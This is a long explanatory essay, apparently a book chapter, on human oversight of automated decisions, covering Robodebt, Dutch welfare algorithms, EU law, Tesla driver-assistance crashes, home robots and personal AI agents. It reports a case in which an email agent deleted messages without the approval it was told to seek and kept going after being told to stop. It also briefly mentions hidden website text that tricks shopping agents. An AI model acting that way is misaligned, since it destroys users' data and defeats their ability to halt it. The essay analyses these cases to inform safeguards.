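The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers looked through the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files and contacted each claimant. If that didn't settle the matter, they required the employer to say what it had paid and when. They seldom averaged income, and when they did, the claimant had usually agreed that the average matched their real income.

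Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt themselves. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

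The officers' calls to employers were the only step that reliably established what people had earned in a given fortnight. The officers seemed dispensable because the scheme began with 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace.

The accused person was now the only one left to check the system's result, and this check was unreliable. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, some probably because the letters went to old addresses. Others logged on and confirmed the yearly income figure, which was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

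The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, just under $2,000 each on average, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share of it. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and the commission was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

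### Why warnings did not stop it

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Department of Human Services then removed the word "averaging" from the cabinet proposal. The revised proposal said that the way income was assessed would not change.

Later warnings did not stop the averaging either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers in 2016 and with the head of the department in January 2017. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, but recalculated those claimants' debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions.

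The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had perhaps the best chance to end the scheme. He asked for the legal advice in early 2017. Officials first held back the 2014 warning and then told him, falsely, that the scheme had since changed. In his report that April, he accepted that the system was following the law, and ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had the draft finalized. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after two claimants had gone to court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged pay could not prove a debt.

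The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister when the cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister.

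In early 2017 the minister responsible for Robodebt added a manual step before the system could average anyone's pay, but over the next few years averaging still went into roughly 52% to 66% of debts. A person who divides pay by 26 gets the same answer as a computer, so a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* was only partly right to sum up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The system was not hard to understand or switch off. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, senior officials had years to act and several written explanations of the fault, but they were under pressure to deliver savings.

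### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a benefit towards childcare, began using a risk classification model in 2013. The model was trained on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it was incorrect. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

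According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing official could see that the model had selected the claim but was not told why its score was high. The score might have come from an implausible number of childcare hours or partly from the parent's nationality. An official who had known that nationality raised the score could have discounted it. Without a reason, the flag was only a hint that something was wrong, and Howard and colleagues' experiment with labelled faces suggests that such hints lower the amount of evidence people need.

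Most of the damage came next, because the tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit. For example, suppose a family received €10,000 and should have added €2,000 of its own but could show only €1,800. A proportionate penalty might have been €1,000, since the family had paid 90% of its share, but the authority would have demanded all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

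Tens of thousands of families got into trouble, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

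The model influenced which parents faced the all-or-nothing rule, and it made foreign parents more likely to be among them. But the rule would have been just as harsh on parents picked at random, and officials also investigated whole groups of parents, without using a score, because those parents used the same childcare agency. Blaming the algorithm alone for ruining families, as people sometimes do, therefore overstates its role.

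### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. MIT Technology Review (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, followed the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and used 15 other characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier applications. It chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic contributed to a score, so a caseworker could see how the score was reached, which the Dutch tax officials could not. The city also hired outside experts and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who opposed using the model at all.

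The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it for bias. The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, although it had no data on nationality. This can happen when other characteristics, such as how often someone has moved, correlate with nationality. The developers gave some past cases more weight and others less until the difference had largely disappeared.

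In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on real applications for three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped the model that November.

One model trained on a few thousand cases can't prove that fair welfare scoring is impossible. A correction that balances error rates in old data may fail with new applicants simply because they are different people. The pilot was useful because it measured the errors before anyone depended on the system, and because the responsible politician was willing to give up a project that had already cost the city hundreds of thousands of euros. Australia's 2015 pilot also produced bad news, but the briefing on it never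 went to the head of the department. Amsterdam's caseworkers now choose whom to investigate as they did before the pilot. They may not choose fairly, since the model learned its first bias from their past investigations.

### The right not to face a purely automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit qualifies. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions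 must contain suitable safeguards, so a claimant's protection depends largely on how well the national parliament wrote that law.

The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities try to prevent this by counting a review only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

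The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. The court held that the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Without this ruling, people could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency had not refused the loan.

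The court did not specify how much reliance on a score is too much. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to welfare. A score that leads directly to a refusal is probably covered, but one that only sends a file to an investigator, as in the Netherlands and Amsterdam, may not affect the claimant enough to count as a decision.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give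 the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

This kind of explanation would have helped Robodebt's victims, whose debt notices did not explain the calculation. A sentence such as "we assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year" would have let the shop worker in the example spot the error at once.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act puts duties on those who make and use AI systems. The Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and to disregard or reverse that output or stop the system.

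Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but see two problems with the duty. First, it falls on the provider, who builds the system, although automation bias also depends on workload, training and management, which the organization using the system controls. That organization must choose competent overseers but has no explicit duty to make them aware of the bias. Second, a breach would be hard to prove, because showing that an official relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right decision, and in many cases nobody does.

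Awareness is a modest goal, since it doesn't always change behavior. McNeill answered emails in his Tesla even though he knew he shouldn't. According to the National Law Review, the duty also won't apply to benefit systems until 2 December 2027, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The same law postponed the rules for AI that is part of regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028.

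Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, and dividing a person's annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it would cover a European Robodebt at least until the agency added a meaningful human check.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

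In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that they do more harm than good in their present form. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In experiments, people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. He also argues that the requirement makes things worse by reassuring people. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise struggle to defend by saying that a person has the final say, and that person takes the blame when the tool fails.

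Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve both. This would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt, because its designers would have had to explain the 95% figure. But the process would be expensive for the many minor tools that governments use, and an agency willing to mislead cabinet might also mislead a review board.

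An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, supports the first half of his argument. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, summarizes it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions with no AI advice, with recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, or with recommendations from a system without that correction. They were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one. In interviews and workshops, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

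It may be unfair to expect a reviewer who sees one case at a time to notice discrimination. Suppose a system rejects 30% of qualified applicants from one group and 20% from another. A reviewer who sees 50 qualified applicants from each group can expect 15 rejections in the first and 10 in the second. Chance typically moves that difference of 5 by about 4 in either direction, so even a reviewer who kept a careful tally couldn't be sure that anything was wrong. With 5,000 from each group, the expected difference is 500, and chance typically moves it by only about 43. An auditor with the full records would quickly find discrimination that reviewers might miss for years.

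Another assumption that the European Data Protection Supervisor considers mistaken is that a reviewer who is allowed to overrule the system can really do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they received. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that staff had questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of the program's decisions. A program that put every jobseeker into one of three groups is unlikely to have been accurate enough to explain such a low rate.

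Explanations can also lead people to make worse decisions. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, the clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The kind of transparency that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and Smart Check aimed at may carry the same risk. A claimant who receives an explanation knows her own income and has a strong reason to look for the mistake, but a busy official may accept a plausible explanation without checking further.

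The paper also argues that reviewers cannot make up for a bad system. Robodebt had a manual step, yet the false debts continued. The Supervisor blames this on targets that rewarded staff for the number of notices they processed. That may be true of the later years, but the first online version was designed to keep staff almost entirely out of the process.

### Reviewers with time, information and authority

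Human review may still work. The Supervisor's paper takes four conditions for it from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and a desire to prevent harm to the people affected. The paper adds that they also need enough time.

The best evidence that such reviewers catch errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a program scores the family's risk from 1 to 20, and a worker decides whether to open an investigation. For a while, a technical fault fed the program wrong data, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated what the scores should have been. The workers had not known which scores were wrong, but they were more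 likely to go against the program's advice in those cases, even when that required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike most laboratory studies, this one examined real decisions by experienced staff. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had information the score did not reflect. They could also ask a supervisor to approve an exception, whereas some Polish advisers had managers who forbade exceptions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found another benefit of human review at the same hotline. The rates at which the county investigated Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points, but would have differed by 20 if it had simply followed the program. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better, and both studies come from one county that had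 put unusual care into its program. Still, their findings are hard to reconcile with the view that reviewers just follow the machine.

If a proper check of a Robodebt file had taken one hour, reviewing 20,000 letters a week would have needed about 570 officers working 35 hours each. That would have greatly reduced the promised savings, which is why agencies that automate to save money are tempted to make the review as short as possible. The Australian government still had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with people who couldn't use the website.

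Even the Allegheny workers could only correct individual scores. Fixing a rule that is wrong for everyone requires someone who can see all the results and has the power to suspend the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that departments publish their rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them. It also called for a clear route for people to challenge decisions.

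Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, doubts that the reforms go far enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he accepts that they protect individual rights better and may help against some wider harms, but thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes. The Royal Commission similarly warned that the success of its recommendations would depend on the will of the government of the day, and on whether politicians stop describing people on benefits as a burden on taxpayers.

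## Household systems: driver assistance, home robots and personal agents

Police officers and benefit officials are paid to check a machine's work, and some are trained to do it. The person overseeing a car, a home robot or a shopping agent is usually just its owner, who may have bought it to have less to think about. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers often acquire driver assistance by buying a newer car. Software updates then add new functions, with written notes but no test.

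### What the driver still has to do

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes and makes turns. Both are Level 2 systems on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over whenever necessary, even without a warning.

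That leaves the driver on the loop for the whole journey. Owners remain legally responsible for every trip, and some use FSD for 95% of them, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

### What drivers did before Autopilot crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas ran into parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes. The agency excluded 489, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for.

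NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 of these frontal crashes where investigators could work it out.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in five seconds, so in more than half of these crashes the driver had plenty of time to react. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable records, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

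These figures show that Tesla's attention checks were weak, since the drivers who crashed had passed them. The checks relied mainly on detecting a hand moving the steering wheel. Bainbridge described a similar problem with plant operators, who could keep a log without noticing the numbers they wrote in it. Because the figures cover only crashes, we can't use them to calculate how often drivers catch the system's mistakes and brake in time.

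Another 111 crashes happened after drivers switched off the automatic steering by accident. A firm enough tug on the wheel cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came within five seconds. Other makers' systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust it too much.

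In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues found that owners could easily ignore the instructions and could opt out of some of the safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

Crash records can't show how drivers' attention changes as they get used to a system. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. Ten had a Volvo that could keep itself in the lane. By the end of the month, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel. They were also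 more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving without assistance.

The study had only ten drivers and measured attention rather than crashes. But it followed the same people over time in ordinary traffic, and it found the decline that Bainbridge would have predicted, which a short test drive would have missed.

### Full Self-Driving in 2026

In October 2025 NHTSA opened one of the investigations into Tesla's newer system, Full Self Driving (FSD). It concerns traffic violations, including running red lights, and covers an estimated 2.9 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). It is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond.

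A second investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software gave no alert or gave one only just before impact. The agency had found nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it stepped up the investigation in March. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of them.

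NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, says the nine drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene. Drivers can see fog but not how badly it affects the cameras, and if the car keeps driving smoothly, they may assume the cameras are unaffected.

This year NHTSA closed one of its Tesla inquiries, into sudden unnecessary braking, although The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* points out that closing an inquiry does not establish that there is no defect.

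Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify three more deadly crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on, and question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. On 13 October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, which would mean that the car's attention monitoring failed too. Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

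Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in November. Its cabin camera can now track the driver's attention in more cases when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should help. But the release notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), also list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles". NHTSA mainly criticized Autopilot for doing a lot by itself while checking the driver's attention only weakly, so it's odd to relax the checks for drivers who choose to go faster.

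The new version also shows a generated video of the car's surroundings, with arrows for the turns it plans to make. This could help drivers predict what the car will do and catch a wrong turn before it starts. But the video is a poor way to check what the car has seen. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces the video, so an object the network misses may well be missing from the video too. To check independently, drivers have to look through the windscreen, which they can't do while watching the video.

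Tesla has also promoted FSD to older people. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company video of a 93-year-old woman who uses it to visit her family and run errands. This independence benefits people who would otherwise have to wait for a lift. But someone who wants the system because of failing eyesight or slow reactions is poorly equipped to supervise it, as a personal injury lawyer points out in the article.

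Cars that need no supervision would remove this problem if they were safe enough. In April, Musk said customers would "probably" get unsupervised FSD by the end of 2026. By October, Tesla was talking about adding the first customer-owned cars to its robotaxi service in the second quarter of 2027.

### Is FSD safer than driving by hand?

Tesla says FSD is nine times safer than a human driver, based on figures it published in October 2026 covering 12 months in North America.

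| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| FSD, with a driver supervising | 6,006,200 | 1.7 |
| A person, in a Tesla with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 4.9 |
| The average US driver, by Tesla's estimate | 660,164 | 15.1 |

No independent body has audited these numbers. The robotics safety researcher Phil Koopman reviewed the previous year's version, and most of his objections seem to apply here too. The average American car is over 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars have, which may explain much of the ninefold gap. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) calculated that comparing FSD with other modern Teslas cut its highway advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8. In the 2026 figures, the same change cuts it from nine times to three.

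He also objects to how Tesla counts collisions. Tesla mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, while the national figure includes cars that were towed away without one going off. Some of the worst crashes destroy the equipment needed to report them. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules go back 30 seconds. A surprised driver may take longer than five seconds to respond.

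Tesla acknowledges that its national estimate relies on assumptions that could make it too high or too low. It considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas the strongest, because the cars and the recording method are the same. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, across all road types.

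That is the better comparison, but drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Suppose that 90% of miles are easy, with 2 collisions per 10 million miles, and 10% are hard, with 30 per 10 million. Suppose also that FSD has no effect on safety, and that drivers use it for half of the easy miles and none of the hard ones. The collision rate would then be 2 per 10 million miles with FSD and about 7 without it, because all the hard miles are driven manually. FSD would look about three and a half times safer than manual driving, even though it made no difference.

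No evidence shows that all of Tesla's gap arises this way. Comparing similar roads removes part of the problem, but it doesn't account for weather, glare, or drivers who take over when traffic looks awkward. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous, and that seems the right conclusion until Tesla lets outsiders see the data.

Even perfect figures would measure the software and its supervisor together, so they wouldn't show how well either would do alone. Tesla claims that version 15 improves the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times, but it has not defined the term or named the baseline. As with the payments program, a supervisor who relaxes could cancel out much of the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the old version made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the new one makes one every 250,000. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year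 would go from meeting an error about every ten months to meeting one about every 21 years, and after a decade without one would have little reason to expect one on any given day.

### The driver as a crumple zone

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

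In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described the verdict as a warning that juries may not accept Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) said Tesla was likely to appeal.

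The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result of that strategy a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

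One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look closed, because the light showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators relied on the panel, and much of the public account afterwards focused on operator error.

McGee only partly fits the idea. He chose to reach for the phone, and Tesla argued that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. He had far more control than the operators Elish described. The nine drivers in the visibility investigation seem to be better examples, if they had no way to know that the cameras' performance had degraded.

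Holding drivers liable for crashes also gives them a reason to watch the road, but their own survival is already a stronger reason, and their attention still drifts. A manufacturer can change the warnings, the driver monitoring and the system's name for millions of cars at once. Making it pay part of the damages gives it a reason to do so, and the jury's split allowed for that while still holding McGee mainly responsible.

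Deciding who should pay also requires knowing what happened, and the maker usually holds the best records. Koopman says that in the Benavides case, Tesla claimed not to have crash data that the car had sent it. A driver without access to the logs may be unable to show that the system, rather than his own inattention, caused a crash.

### Robots at home

Besides letting a machine act unsupervised, as some drivers do, people may carry out its bad instructions themselves. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, using a companion robot in a University of Hertfordshire research house. The robot worked properly for half of the 40 participants, but for the other half it moved erratically and made obvious mistakes. It then asked each participant to do strange things, such as throw away someone's unopened letters and pour orange juice into a potted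 plant.

People who had seen the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the other participants to do what it asked, and most complied. Willingness depended more on the request than on how well the robot had worked, and participants were more reluctant to do things they couldn't undo.

The study probably overstates how readily people would obey a robot at home. The participants knew they were in an experiment, and may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to play along or would not let them do real harm. The more useful finding is that their trust ratings reflected how well the robot worked, but how much they relied on it hardly changed. A survey alone would have suggested that their trust was well calibrated.

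Most household robots interact with people much less. A robot vacuum maps the rooms, plans a route and returns to its charger without help, and the worst it usually does is get stuck or spread a mess. In 2025, Roborock started selling one with a small arm that can pick up socks and other light objects.

Humanoid robots are meant to do more kinds of chores, but for now they need more human help. The Californian company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. The company said Neo would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls it remotely, and the recordings help to train the software. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo before the launch, a remote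 operator controlled everything she saw it do, including loading three items into a dishwasher, which took five minutes.

A remote operator is also a human in the loop, but one the owner doesn't employ or know. This is probably safer than relying on immature software, since someone is paying full attention to every movement, but it reduces the owner's privacy. 1X says its operators can't connect without the owner's approval, and that owners can blur people in the video and mark rooms as off limits. Those protections depend on the company, and earlier products give some reason for caution. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media through workers hired to label them.

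Remote operation also makes it harder to judge what the robot can do on its own. An owner who watches Neo fold a shirt neatly may credit the software with the operator's skill, and then leave the robot to do the job alone. Lights on the robot show when a person is in control, but they help only if the owner sees them.

### The agent that kept deleting email

A personal agent can do more damage than a robot vacuum cleaner because it works with its owner's passwords. OpenClaw is a free program that connects a large language model to the user's email, calendar, files and other accounts. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, so people can use it from their phones.

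In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how her AI agent had gone wrong. It had done well for weeks on a small, unimportant inbox. She then used it on her real inbox, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway, and kept going after she told it several times from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer it was working on, "like I was defusing a bomb", to shut it down.

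Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the owner's instructions and each email the agent reads count towards that limit. When the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. She believed the summary had left out her earlier instruction to wait for approval, so the model still had the task of clearing out the inbox but no rule about asking first.

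This explains the missing rule better than the ignored messages. The messages were probably ignored because a message to an agent is only more text for the model to read, and the software may hold it back until the current series of actions has finished. The model then has to interpret the message and change course. Ending the program works regardless of how the model interprets the situation, but Yue could do that only from the computer itself.

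She called it a rookie mistake, which puts too much of the blame on her. Few owners of such agents will know more than she does about how they fail, and she took sensible precautions by testing the agent on a small inbox and telling it to ask before acting. Weeks of success justified trusting it with that inbox. But the inbox was too small to fill the context window, so she had no evidence of how the agent would behave when a larger one did.

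Her account is a single case and she is the only witness, but the remedy doesn't depend on the details. Important rules should be enforced outside the text that the model reads. Yue could have given the agent permission to read and label messages but not to delete them, and no summary could have removed that limit. The software could also ask before each deletion, but people tire of such requests, as programmers who use coding agents have found.

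### Agents that shop

Money can be harder to get back than deleted email, which is often recoverable for a few weeks. Breeden said in June 2026 that shoppers and merchants had so far used AI agents mainly for recommendations, with a person still making the purchase. Technology companies and payment firms are now working to automate the purchase too, so that someone could tell an agent to "refill my fridge". She named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues for regulators and the industry to settle.

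A person who sees a basket and presses "buy" has clearly agreed to the purchase. An agent that refills the fridge every week needs permission in advance for purchases that nobody has chosen yet. UK payment rules already let a customer consent to a series of payments, as with a subscription, but a subscription usually has a known seller and a fairly predictable price. The more freedom the agent has, the less clearly the customer has agreed to any particular purchase.

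Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to record such permissions. A customer who is present signs a digital statement of the exact items and price. A customer who won't be present signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than £150 as soon as they go on sale, and the agent may buy only what meets them. The signature can prove what the customer allowed, but not that the agent chose well, and conditions loose enough to be convenient leave a lot of room for bad choices.

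Many of those choices would be too small to argue about. Imagine an agent that spends £100 a week on 30 items and gets 2% of them wrong. Over a year it buys 1,560 items, and about 31 of them are mistakes that together cost just over £100. The owner may not notice most of them. An agent supplier with a million such customers could see the pattern at once, but it has less reason to look, particularly if the errors favour sellers that pay it a commission.

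Larger mistakes will lead to disputes, and existing rules fit them awkwardly. US law limits customers' losses from unauthorized transfers out of their bank accounts, often to $50 if they report the transfer quickly. The limit doesn't apply to transfers by someone the customer has given access to the account, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If an AI agent counts as such a person, its owner might have no claim under this rule when it buys the wrong thing. If it doesn't, a bank might have to refund purchases that the customer more or less asked for.

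A shopping agent's owner, its developer, the seller or the payment company could each have to pay for an unwanted purchase. Who pays might reasonably depend on what went wrong. An owner who gave a vague instruction has a weaker claim than one whose agent exceeded a signed limit. The seller is the obvious one to pay if its website contained hidden text designed to trick agents into buying more. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot itself was responsible. That ruling settles little about shopping agents, because Air Canada ran its own chatbot, while a shopper's agent typically runs on a model from a company that has no contract with the seller.

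The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. Breeden also wants to avoid each AI firm and payment system developing its own incompatible way for agents to deal with merchants. Until there are common rules, a low spending limit on a separate card protects the owner better than careful instructions, because the bank enforces the limit even if the agent loses its instructions.

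## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

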